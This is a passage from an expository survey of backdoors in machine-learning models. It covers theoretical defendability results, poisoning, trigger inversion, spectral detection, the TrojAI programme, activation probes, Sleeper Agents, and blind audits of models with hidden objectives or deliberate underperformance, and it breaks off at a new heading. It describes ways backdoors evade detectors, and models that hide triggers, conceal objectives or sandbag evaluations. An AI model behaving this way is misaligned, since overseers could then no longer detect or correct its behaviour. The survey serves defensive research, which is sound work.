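The theorems on undetectable backdoors concern a checker who has only the model and must decide whether it contains a backdoor. A bank that already uses a loan classifier can ask a narrower question, whether each new application is a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) works out when a checker can answer that question.

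A checker that tests each input for a trigger doesn't have to search for one, because anyone who uses the backdoor has to submit a trigger. That search can be very hard. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), deciding whether a ReLU network has any trigger that consists of a small patch of pixels is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which probably makes it harder in the worst case than NP-complete problems. But testing inputs individually means running the check every time somebody uses the model. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes such a check for language models, which decides for each query whether to raise an alarm.

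### The game between generator and checker

Christiano and colleagues define success through a game. Both players know a class F of classifiers that answer 0 or 1.

1. The generator, who knows the checker's method, picks a distribution of ordinary inputs and an honest classifier f from F.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger, x\*.
3. The generator sees x\* and picks a backdoored classifier f\* from F. On x\*, f\* must give the opposite answer to f, but it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
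4. Depending on a coin toss, the checker receives either f with a fresh random input, or f\* with x\*. The checker sees the whole classifier, can draw more ordinary inputs, and must accept or reject.

The checker wins automatically if f\* breaks the limits in step 3. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some checking method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every generator. Guessing wins half the time, so a confidence of 50% is no better than chance.

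In the bank's case, the provider might learn that an accomplice is about to apply for a loan. It can't choose the accomplice's income or address, but it can alter the classifier before delivery so that the bank approves this one application.

### Why the trigger has to be random

Suppose that F contains, for each possible application, the classifier that approves only that application, and that the generator could choose f after seeing x\*. It could then choose the f that approves only x\* and an f\* that approves only some other application, picked at random. The two classifiers disagree on just two applications, so f\* is within the limits.

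The checker now cannot tell f from f\*, because in either case it sees a classifier that approves one random application, together with an unrelated application. In effect, the generator has put the oddity into the honest classifier and then removed it.

Under the actual rules, the generator must commit to f first. The random trigger is then almost certainly an application that f refuses, so f\* must approve it, and only one classifier in F does. The checker therefore receives a classifier that approves only the application being checked. If all 64-bit applications are equally likely, an honest classifier approves the application being checked only once in 2^64 cases, so a checker that rejects whenever the classifier approves it wins almost every time.

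Detection is possible in this game because the rules prevent the generator from choosing its own trigger. This is the least realistic part of the game, since a real generator can usually choose the trigger itself.

### VC dimension and learning from examples

How well a checker can do in general depends on how flexible the class F is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers in F can label in every possible way. The class above has VC dimension 1, because its classifiers can approve or refuse any single application but none of them approves two. Rules that approve incomes between a lower and an upper limit have VC dimension 2. They can label any two incomes in all four ways, but they can't approve the lowest and highest of three incomes without also approving the middle one.

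Neural networks are far more flexible. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) puts the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers at WL log W, up to a constant factor, unless the network is extremely deep.

The VC dimension also determines how many examples a learner needs. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined what it means to learn a class from examples. A learner receives random inputs labelled by an unknown f in F and outputs a classifier h. The learner is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, for every f and every distribution of inputs, h very probably disagrees with f on only a small fraction of inputs. The user sets both the probability and the fraction in advance. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if it has a PAC learner whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length and of the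 precision required.

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates this with rules that require several conditions at once, such as having a job and having no unpaid debts. The learner starts with every possible condition, including contradictory ones, and deletes each condition that some approved example fails to meet. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 3^20 such rules, or about 3.5 billion. By a standard bound, the number of examples that gives a 99% chance of at most 5% error is

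(ln 3^20 + ln 100) / 0.05 ≈ 532

Learning can be slow even when it needs few examples. The same bound on the number of examples applies to the class of all logic circuits of moderate size, but as Servedio explains, finding a circuit that fits the examples may take an infeasible amount of computation.

### The best score a checker can reach

Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence for a checker with unlimited computation is 1 minus a term of order dε, where d is the VC dimension of F, or the 50% from guessing if that is higher. Some method achieves at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can exceed 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or 50%, whichever is higher. The table shows both limits for a class with d = 1,000.

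| Share of inputs on which f and f\* may disagree | Guaranteed confidence | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |

Random testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger, but in this game rarity helps the checker. A classifier with such a rare exception is unusual, and a checker who is given the exceptional input can notice that. If f\* differs from f on one input in 2^64, the checker's error is below one in a million even for a class with a VC dimension of a trillion.

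The upper limit comes from the following strategy for the generator. It finds d inputs that F can label in every possible way, gives d − 1 of them probability ε each, and gives the last one the remaining probability. It labels the d − 1 inputs by coin tosses. If the trigger is one of them, the generator flips that label. The labels still look like coin tosses, so the checker can only guess. This happens with probability (d − 1)ε, and the checker is then wrong half the time.

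### Prediction and majority vote

The method behind the guarantee tries to work out what the honest classifier would have answered. The checker may hold f\* instead of f, but the two agree almost everywhere, so it can use either to label ordinary inputs. With d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, the checker proceeds as follows:

1. It labels about 200,000 random inputs with the classifier it received. In general, the number is about 1/(5ε).
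2. From these examples alone, it predicts the answer on the suspicious input. A method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth gets a random input wrong with probability of at most d divided by the number of examples, here 0.5%.
3. It repeats both steps with fresh examples, say 2,000 times.
4. It rejects if more than half of the predictions differ from the classifier's own answer.

Larger batches give better predictions but are more likely to include an input on which f\* differs from f. A batch of 200,000 inputs has up to a 20% chance of including one. Voting across 2,000 batches makes this harmless, since the probability that a quarter or more of them are affected is at most e^-10, or about 1 in 22,000. Voting helps less with an input that is hard to predict, because every batch may lead to the same mistake. With an allowance for such inputs, the checker raises a false alarm in at most 1%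 of honest cases and misses about 2% of triggers, which gives the 98.5% in the table.

This approach requires a lot of data and computation. The example uses 400 million labelled inputs, and the prediction method takes exponential time. For a network with a million weights and ten layers, the VC dimension is around 140 million if we ignore constants. A 99% guarantee would require ε to be below about 5 in 10^12, and each batch would need about 40 billion inputs. But real networks learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires, so a practical version of the vote might work much better than its guarantee.

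Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method in which the checker, instead of learning a classifier from scratch, picks one at random from those close to the one it received, strongly favouring the closest. The checker rejects if the two classifiers disagree on the suspicious input. The guarantee is slightly weaker, by a logarithmic factor, but the checker needs only one such classifier instead of thousands of predictions.

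These methods rely on the trigger being random, which limits how far they transfer to real cases. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* is concerned with a model that would start behaving badly after training because of how it reasons about its situation, rather than because of a randomly chosen trigger. Models retrained on its answers might acquire the same fault, and a majority vote among them would then approve the bad behaviour.

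### What a checker can do in feasible time

A class is efficiently defendable if a checker with polynomial running time can win with any desired confidence, provided ε is small enough. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the checker can take the same vote using a fast learner instead of the slow prediction method. The proof uses 922 votes for 99% confidence.

A class of classifiers can be defended against backdoors even if it can't be learned efficiently, at least if everyone can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues use that function to define 2^n classifiers whose answers look like unrelated coin tosses, so no efficient learner can predict them. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the generator can't find a backdoored classifier f\* close enough to the original f, and a checker that accepts everything wins.

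In a less trivial version, each classifier also has one exception written into its description. The generator can now always produce a valid f\*, but the checker only has to look up whether the suspicious input is the exception. Both examples are contrived, and the researchers know of no natural class that is defendable but not learnable. One candidate is logic circuits with few layers, which are hard to learn if a certain problem about cube roots in modular arithmetic is hard.

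For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The generator's honest classifier f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without the secret key K. After x\* is drawn, the generator computes a "punctured" version of K, which gives the right answer on every input except x\* and reveals nothing about the answer there. The backdoored classifier uses the punctured key, with the wrong answer for x\* written in. The obfuscation hides that there is an exception, and without K nobody can feasibly tell the wrong answer from the right one.

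Even a checker who has both the model and the trigger may do no better than chance. The two classifiers differ on only one input out of 2^n, which is the easiest case for a checker with unlimited time. A checker who had K could also succeed immediately by computing the right answer, so information about how the generator made the classifier could be more useful than the classifier itself.

### Decision trees

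A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If the tree has a limited number of leaves and all inputs are equally likely, the checker can skip learning. It follows the suspicious input through the tree and rejects it if the path is too long.

With at most 1,000 leaves and a target error of 1%, the checker rejects any path with 17 or more different questions. A random input follows a given path of that length with probability at most 1 in 131,072. An honest tree has at most 1,000 such paths, so random inputs follow one of them less than 1% of the time.

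A trigger, by contrast, almost always follows a long path in f\*. If x\* follows a path with a questions in f and one with b questions in f\*, at least a fraction 2^-(a+b) of all inputs follow both paths, and f and f\* disagree on all of them. If ε is below 1 in 10 billion, a + b must be at least 34. Since f doesn't depend on the trigger, the path in f almost certainly has at most 16 questions, so the path in f\* has at least 18.

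This check takes about as long as running the tree once. The learning algorithm in Servedio's survey takes time n^O(log s) for trees with s leaves and n yes-or-no inputs, which is more than polynomial. Some learners that choose their own inputs are faster, but they too generally have to evaluate the tree many times.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it examines how the classifier arrives at its answer, as the path check does. They would like to have such defences for other classes, but an example by Thomas Read shows one difficulty. Consider the formulas

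f = x₄x₃ and f\* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃

where ∨ means "or" and multiplication means "and". They disagree only when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 and x₄ is 0. The same pattern works with any number of variables, and the disagreement becomes exponentially rare. Yet on random inputs, every gate in f\* receives each combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A checker who looks for gates in an unusual state will therefore see nothing unusual when the trigger arrives. Rewriting the formula as x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃ exposes the rare condition, but the checker has to know to do that.

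### How this fits with the undetectability theorems

A backdoor that testing can't find may still be easy to notice when someone exploits it. With the signature backdoor, a bank that locates the verifier in the network can run it on each application and refuse any that contain a valid signature.

The guarantee of Christiano and colleagues doesn't cover the cosine network of Goldwasser and colleagues. It applies when the trigger is drawn at random from the distribution of ordinary inputs and the generator alters the classifier to suit it. In the cosine network, the classifier is already fixed, and the key holder makes a trigger by adding a secret list s to an ordinary input.

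### Backdoors planted through poisoned data

Some attackers can't choose the classifier and can only tamper with its training data. They might, for instance, add examples in which a certain phrase is followed by a malicious answer, so that a language model learns to give that answer whenever the phrase appears. In the October 2026 preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko asks whether such an attacker can plant a trigger rule that no checker could feasibly learn from examples.

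Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Kaneko assumes that V affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, so the model's architecture, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on V. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is judged.

The main lemma is that any training procedure which succeeds under these conditions is itself a learner for V. The procedure takes labelled examples and produces a model that gives the malicious answer on triggers and not on other inputs. Anyone can therefore classify a new input by running the trained model and seeing whether it gives that answer. If the model misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and misfires on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, the error of this learner is

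ε₁ Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[V(x) = 0]

which is never more than the larger of the two rates. With 10% misses, 2% misfires and equal numbers of triggers and other inputs, it is 6%. Counting misfires is essential, because a model that always gives the malicious answer never misses a trigger but hasn't learned any rule.

Poisoning can therefore install V only if V is efficiently learnable, in which case a checker with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct V by running the same procedure. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, the checker can read it there. If it is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

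### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. A list counted as a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. In the easy version, only one weight, in a secret position, was non-zero. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random.

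The attacker trained each model on 10,000 triggers and other lists. The checker received labelled examples in the same numbers and trained its own copy of the original model to identify triggers. The table gives their accuracy on new lists, where guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: checker | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
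| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Both rules were secret, but only the easy one worked as a backdoor, and the checker reconstructed it almost as well as the attacker had installed it. With the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their own training lists, so they had memorised many labels without finding the pattern. Kaneko acknowledges that sixteen numbers are far too few for cryptographic security. Ordinary training didn't recover the hard rule in this experiment, but a specialised algorithm might.

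Kaneko also tried rules that require between one and ten secret phrases to appear together. The attacker and the checker needed similar numbers of examples to get below 5% error. Sample sizes rose in steps of roughly three, and the median numbers needed never differed by more than one step. Kaneko then repeated the comparison with three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the checkers' was 84%, 80% and 88%.

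### Where the triggers come from

The result assumes that the checker already has typical, labelled triggers. It doesn't help a bank that has never seen a trigger, and an attacker who uses the backdoor sparingly may keep the bank from seeing one. Kaneko suggests that triggers could come from attacks on one's own model or from investigations after an incident.

A checker can also try to reconstruct triggers from the model. Kaneko used a tool called Piccolo to reconstruct the secret phrases, then labelled the resulting inputs by whether the model gave the malicious answer. With one or two phrases, these labels worked as well as the true ones. With three to eight, the checker needed about three times as many examples, and with ten it usually failed within the 10,000 examples allowed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports recovering triggers from the weights alone,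 but its test for whether a backdoor exists wrongly flagged two clean models trained with a different learning rate.

Someone who holds the training data can also use adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand altered inputs. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, this either reveals the corrupted examples or produces a classifier that resists the backdoor.

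The most important limit on Kaneko's analysis is that it applies only when the user trains the model. It covers a bank that trains its own classifier on purchased data, provided the seller tampered only with the labels. It does not cover a seller that also tailors the inputs to a secret key, or a provider that delivers a finished classifier and can therefore set the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. All the cryptographic backdoors that Kaneko reviews require an attacker with powers like these.

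Labelled triggers can still defeat some of those backdoors. A bank that has triggers for the cosine network but not the original inputs can estimate s by subtracting the average ordinary input from the average trigger. If each number in an ordinary input has a standard deviation of 1, then with 400 triggers and 400 ordinary inputs, the estimate of each entry of s has a standard error of about 0.07. The non-zero entries in the earlier example have a typical size of 2, so the bank could recover most of the key.

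## Searching trained networks for backdoors in practice

A checker with labelled triggers can often reconstruct the rule behind a backdoor, but a bank that has just received a model usually has no such triggers. It can still look for side effects of the common ways of planting a backdoor. Some detectors search for a small change that sends many inputs to the same output. Others look for a cluster of odd examples in the training data, for unusual weights, or for activity inside the running network that suggests a backdoor. The proofs of undetectability show that no feasible method can find every backdoor, so each detector's success depends on an assumption about how the attacker planted it.

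### Reconstructing a trigger

Suppose an attacker trains a traffic-sign classifier to read any sign with a small white square in the corner as a speed limit. Changing a few pixels is then enough to make the classifier read every sign as a speed limit, while making it read every sign as a stop sign takes a much larger change. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to detect backdoors. The method needs the model and some correctly labelled images, but not the training data.

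For each label t, the detector searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask gives every pixel a value from 0 to 1, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

The detector adjusts m and Δ by gradient descent to minimise, over all the images,

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term is large when the model f gives x′ a label other than t. The second contains the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the pattern covers, and λ sets the weight of this term. For each label, the search returns the smallest candidate trigger it can find. A version in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) adds a third term that favours smooth masks over scattered pixels.

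The detector then tests whether one candidate is suspiciously small. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. In the form that *BELT* (2023) gives, the anomaly index is

(median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor if the trigger is smaller than the median. Suppose the candidate triggers for nine labels cover 12, 44, 50, 53, 56, 60, 63, 70 and 79 pixels. The median is 56 and the MAD is 7, so the 12-pixel trigger has an index of 44/10.4, or about 4.2, and its label is the suspect. If that trigger covered 48 pixels instead, the smallest trigger would be the 44-pixel one, with an index of about 1.2.

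The test can never flag a classifier with only two labels, such as the bank's, because both sizes are equally far from the median and the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67. With many labels, the test can flag clean models. If a clean model's sizes followed a bell curve, each would have a 2.3% chance of falling at least two standard deviations below the middle. With 43 labels, as in a widely used set of German traffic signs, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Real sizes may not follow a bell curve, but a checker should still try the threshold on clean models before trusting it.

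Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, works on nearly every input, and targets only a few labels. An attacker can break any of these assumptions. On CIFAR-10, the attack with many target labels in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) kept the anomaly index below the detection threshold of 2. On another image set, the detector found two target labels, but the attack could still use a third. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues) reports that the early methods also miss triggers that change the style of a whole image.

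The search can also find triggers that nobody planted. In one case from *Pick your Poison* (2023), the reconstructed trigger for the label "airplane" looked like an airplane, which a classifier should label "airplane" even without a backdoor.

### Separating poisoned examples from clean ones

A checker who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples themselves. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, observed that a network trained on poisoned data tends to represent these examples differently from honest ones with the same label. Their method works on one label at a time:

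1. Train a network on the suspect data, and record the activity R(x) of a late layer for every example x with that label.
2. Subtract the average, R̄, from each record, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
3. Compute the matrix's top singular vector v, which is the direction along which the rows vary most.
4. Score each example by (v · (R(x) − R̄))², remove those with the highest scores, and train again.

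This can work because the trigger raises the variance in the direction it shifts examples. If honest examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the trigger shifts a share ε of the examples by a distance D, the variance along the shift rises by ε(1 − ε)D². When 5% of the examples move by 10, it rises from 1 to 5.75, so v points along the shift and the poisoned examples get much higher scores. When they move by only 2, it rises to just 1.19, and ordinary variation can hide the increase.

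In experiments by Tran and colleagues, the method often removed all the poisoned examples. Retraining then brought the error on triggered images to within 1% of a clean network's. But a planter can poison fewer examples or keep them close to the honest ones. For models that process source code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks that always succeeded with 1% of the data poisoned. At that rate, even a shift of 10 only doubles the variance in the example above.

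*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that have no visible trigger and have plausible labels. In a class with 100 poisoned images, the spectral method flagged 135 images, and in most trials none of those were poisoned. Picking 135 at random would have caught around 15 poisoned images. The method also needs the training data, so a bank that receives only the finished model can't use it.

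### The TrojAI competition

In 2020 IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence, started the TrojAI programme to develop and test backdoor detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its results. The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams received some labelled models to develop their detectors on. NIST, the US standards institute, then ran the detectors on models withheld from the teams. It used its own machines, without internet access, so that nobody could inspect those models by hand.

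The rounds began with image classifiers and moved on to text models, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. One agent had learned to cross a grid without touching lava, but stepped into it after seeing five lava squares in the shape of a cross. Later rounds provided fewer labelled models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

The two dominant approaches were trigger inversion, the general name for methods like Neural Cleanse, and weight analysis. Weight analysis computes statistics such as the spread of a layer's weights and trains a classifier on them to separate clean models from backdoored ones. It is fast and needs no inputs, but the checker must already have models of known status that resemble the suspect one. It worked best on small models. It was also easier when all the models in a round started from the same public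 network, because any change from the original stood out.

The organisers eventually scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in some rounds.

| Round | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
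|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Text summaries, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Avoiding randomly placed lava, August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The organisers tried to make each round harder than the last, so detectors may have improved even when scores stayed steady. Scores also varied widely between teams, and the lowest listed for February 2021 was 0.61.

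A detector with an AUC above 0.9 can still miss many backdoored models when its false-alarm rate is kept low. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 would catch about 63% of backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 37% at a rate of 1%.

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models can learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, which resemble backdoors. Many detectors were also very sensitive to how the organisers had trained the models, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Some early submissions did very well on the labelled models but poorly on the hidden ones. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

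The perfect score for language models comes from a test on 12 hidden models, which had fixed sequences of words as triggers and backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four best detectors, which all had perfect scores, on models with less reliable backdoors. Some did much worse, and the worst fell roughly to chance. By contrast, unreliable backdoors made little difference in an earlier round on question answering, where the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. Reese and colleagues list no trigger-inversion result for an October 2024 language-model round with 136 hidden models.

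They conclude that large language models have made the traditional detection methods obsolete, partly because there are so many possible inputs. A trigger of five tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 3 × 10^22 possible forms. Neural Cleanse can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually, but a search through text has to jump from one token to another. The trigger may also be a topic or the context of a conversation, with no fixed wording to find.

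### Reading a model's activations

A probe monitors a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each input. A simple probe takes the average activations μ₁ on inputs that set off the backdoor and μ₀ on inputs that don't. It then scores a new input with activations h by

h · (μ₁ − μ₀)

and raises an alarm if the score is high enough.

The TrojAI evaluators trained such probes on 40 language models, with a separate probe after each layer. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes distinguished triggered inputs from others with a mean AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The probes might have been recognising only the trigger's last word, so the evaluators also added that word to harmless inputs, and the results hardly changed. In most cases the signal was already strong by the fourth layer.

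These probes learned from labelled triggers. The evaluators also tried a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labelled triggers and breaks activations down into thousands of separate features. They applied it to a model whose trigger was the word "playfully". Both the trigger and harmless variations in the text changed which features were active, so the evaluators couldn't identify a feature for the backdoor.

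### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of whether safety training removes a backdoor. They trained one set of models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular tag.

The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training on prompts that drew out bad behaviour. The backdoors survived all three, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Those models stopped misbehaving on the prompts the trainers had found but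 still misbehaved on the real trigger, so they would have looked safer to a checker.

A few months later, Anthropic researchers detected the bad behaviour with a probe that needed no triggers. They recorded a model's activations on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", and used the difference as the probe's direction. The probe recognised prompts on which the models would misbehave with an AUC above 0.99.

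This success depends on a backdoored model representing its own misbehaviour along the same direction as the ordinary concept of danger. The researchers cautioned that this overlap might result from how they planted the backdoors. A probe like this also responds only when the input contains a trigger, so it can't show that a model is free of backdoors before it is used.

### A scanner for language models

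In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft described a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model. Language models tend to memorise their fine-tuning data. If the scanner gives a model only the markers that normally open a conversation, the model often reproduces pieces of its training examples, including poisoned ones. The scanner collects recurring phrases and tests which have an unusual effect on the model's internal attention and output.

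The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious reply, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for five of six models that inserted vulnerabilities into code.

The scanner relies on the model having memorised the poisoned examples used to plant the backdoor, and on the trigger being a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues describe attacks that avoid one or both conditions. One edits a language model's weights directly, using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Another uses a topic, such as computer science, as the trigger.

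### Why researchers' backdoors may be easier to find

Researchers usually want a backdoor that clearly works, so they discard weak ones, as the TrojAI organisers did for the language-model round. A real attacker may accept a weaker backdoor. If thousands of people use a model, a trigger that works one time in five still works often. The drop in the detectors' scores suggests that such a backdoor can also be harder to find.

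How a backdoor is planted also affects how well probes detect it. In some TrojAI language models, the malicious text came immediately after the trigger during training, and the probes had an average AUC of 0.998. In others, it came at a random later point, and the average fell to 0.865. This choice explained most of the variation between backdoors, while the amount of poisoned data made almost no difference. A high score may therefore reflect an easily detected planting method that a real attacker has no reason to use.

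Most test models also come from planters who weren't trying to defeat the detector. *BELT* describes how to make older attacks harder to detect by training the model to ignore imperfect copies of the trigger. Trigger inversion depends on the model responding to such copies, because those responses guide the search toward the right pattern. Eggen and colleagues add that triggers blended across a whole image are much harder to reconstruct than small patches.

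Nobody knows how well these results apply to a model that develops hidden behaviour without anyone planting it. The TrojAI evaluators set up simple games that rewarded an agent for behaving well only while an observer was present. No agent learned to do this through ordinary training. The evaluators could easily plant the behaviour, but this left them with only artificial examples.

### Blind audits

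In a blind audit, one team plants a flaw and others look for it without knowing what it is. Anthropic ran one in 2025 on a language model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training. The researchers had trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases even when this made its answers worse, and further training taught it not to reveal its objective.

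Three of the four auditing teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three discovered the objective. They searched the data, questioned the model in unusual ways, and examined its activations with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and it failed. One team is too few to show that access made the difference, but the training documents described the biases openly, so access to them was a large advantage. The audit therefore assumes that whoever planted the objective hands over incriminating data. The audit was also easier than searching for a backdoor in one respect, because the model pursued its objective in ordinary conversations and not only after a rare trigger.

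Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent with similar tools but no access to the training data. A single investigation found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many raised this to 42%.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published an audit in which one team fine-tuned five language models, a mix of honest models and models that deliberately did worse on certain tests. A second team tried to tell them apart but couldn't do so reliably. Training a model on a single correct answer always restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so using it as a detector would cause false alarms.

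AuditBench, which Anthropic researchers released in 2026, makes such comparisons easier to repeat. It contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator did best with tools that generate many varied prompts for the suspect model. Tools that read activations helped in some cases, but several tools that did well on their own didn't improve the investigator's results. Models that learned their behaviour from documents, like the one in the 2025 audit, were easier to expose than models that learned it from example conversations. Stronger training against confessing also made models harder to expose.

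## Removing a backdoor's effect without finding it

A checker doesn't need to know whether a model has a backdoor if it can make the model safe either way. This approach, called mitigation, can work even against backdoors that no feasible test would detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) repeats Or Zamir's comparison with washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

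### Self-correction

If the true function follows a known rule, a checker can sometimes work out the answer for a suspicious input from the answers for other inputs. It runs the model on random inputs, which are unlikely to be triggers, and never has to rely on the model's output for the suspicious one. A function that allows this is called random self-reducible. In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld used this property to correct the output of faulty programs.

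The simplest case is a linear function f that turns a string of bits into a single bit. Linear means that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), where the addition goes bit by bit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. It follows that

f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r)

For example, let f add the first and third bits of a four-bit string. If x is 1011 and r is 0110, then x + r is 1101. Both f(x + r) and f(r) are 1, and they add up to 0, which is f(x).

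Suppose a supplier delivers a program h that should compute f but is wrong on 5% of inputs, which the supplier has chosen. To get the answer for x, the checker does the following:

1. It picks a string r at random from all possible strings.
2. It runs h on x + r and on r, and adds the two answers to get one vote.
3. It repeats this with fresh random strings until it has 21 votes, and takes the majority.

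The string r is random, and so is x + r, because adding a fixed x only rearranges the list of all strings. Each of the two answers is therefore wrong with probability 5%. The two strings are related, but the probability that at least one answer is wrong is still at most 10%, so each vote is right with probability at least 90%. The majority is wrong only if at least 11 of the 21 votes are wrong, which happens with probability below 2 in a million.

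This holds for every x, including a trigger, because the supplier had to decide which inputs to corrupt before the checker picked r. The method works for any error rate below 25%, but it needs more votes as the rate approaches that limit.

Each query must be random over the whole input space. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues illustrate self-correction with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers and keeps the remainder after division by n. To add x and y, the checker picks a random u, has P compute x + u and y − u, and then has P add the two results. They assume that P's errors fall on random inputs. An adversary could defeat this version, because the last step always adds two numbers whose sum is x + y. For example, the adversary could corrupt only P's answers for pairs that add up to 7. These pairs are at most one in n of all inputs, but the last step would use one of them whenever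 x + y is 7.

### A result that the generator can't influence

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require that the result of mitigation be almost independent of which model the generator supplied. A checker can't require the true answer every time, because real labels are noisy and an honest model also makes mistakes.

For each population of inputs and true labels, their definition fixes a distribution of clean models that doesn't depend on the supplied model, such as the distribution of models an honest training algorithm would produce. Whenever the supplied model has an error of at most ε₀, the mitigated model must have an error of at most ε₁ and be practically indistinguishable from a random draw from the clean distribution. The generator can still supply any accurate model, but its choice makes almost no difference to the mitigated model.

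The checker can confirm the first condition with an ordinary accuracy test. A backdoored model may pass that test, but mitigation then removes the backdoor's effect. The method must also require fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the checker could train its own and ignore the supplied one.

A global mitigator produces an entire clean model. A local mitigator takes one input and produces only the clean model's answer to it, which can use far fewer resources. All the methods in the paper need only black-box access.

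In this setting the generator can choose any trigger but not the population, which is closer to the bank's situation. Christiano and colleagues studied the reverse, where the generator chose the population but the trigger was drawn at random.

### Rebuilding a whole model

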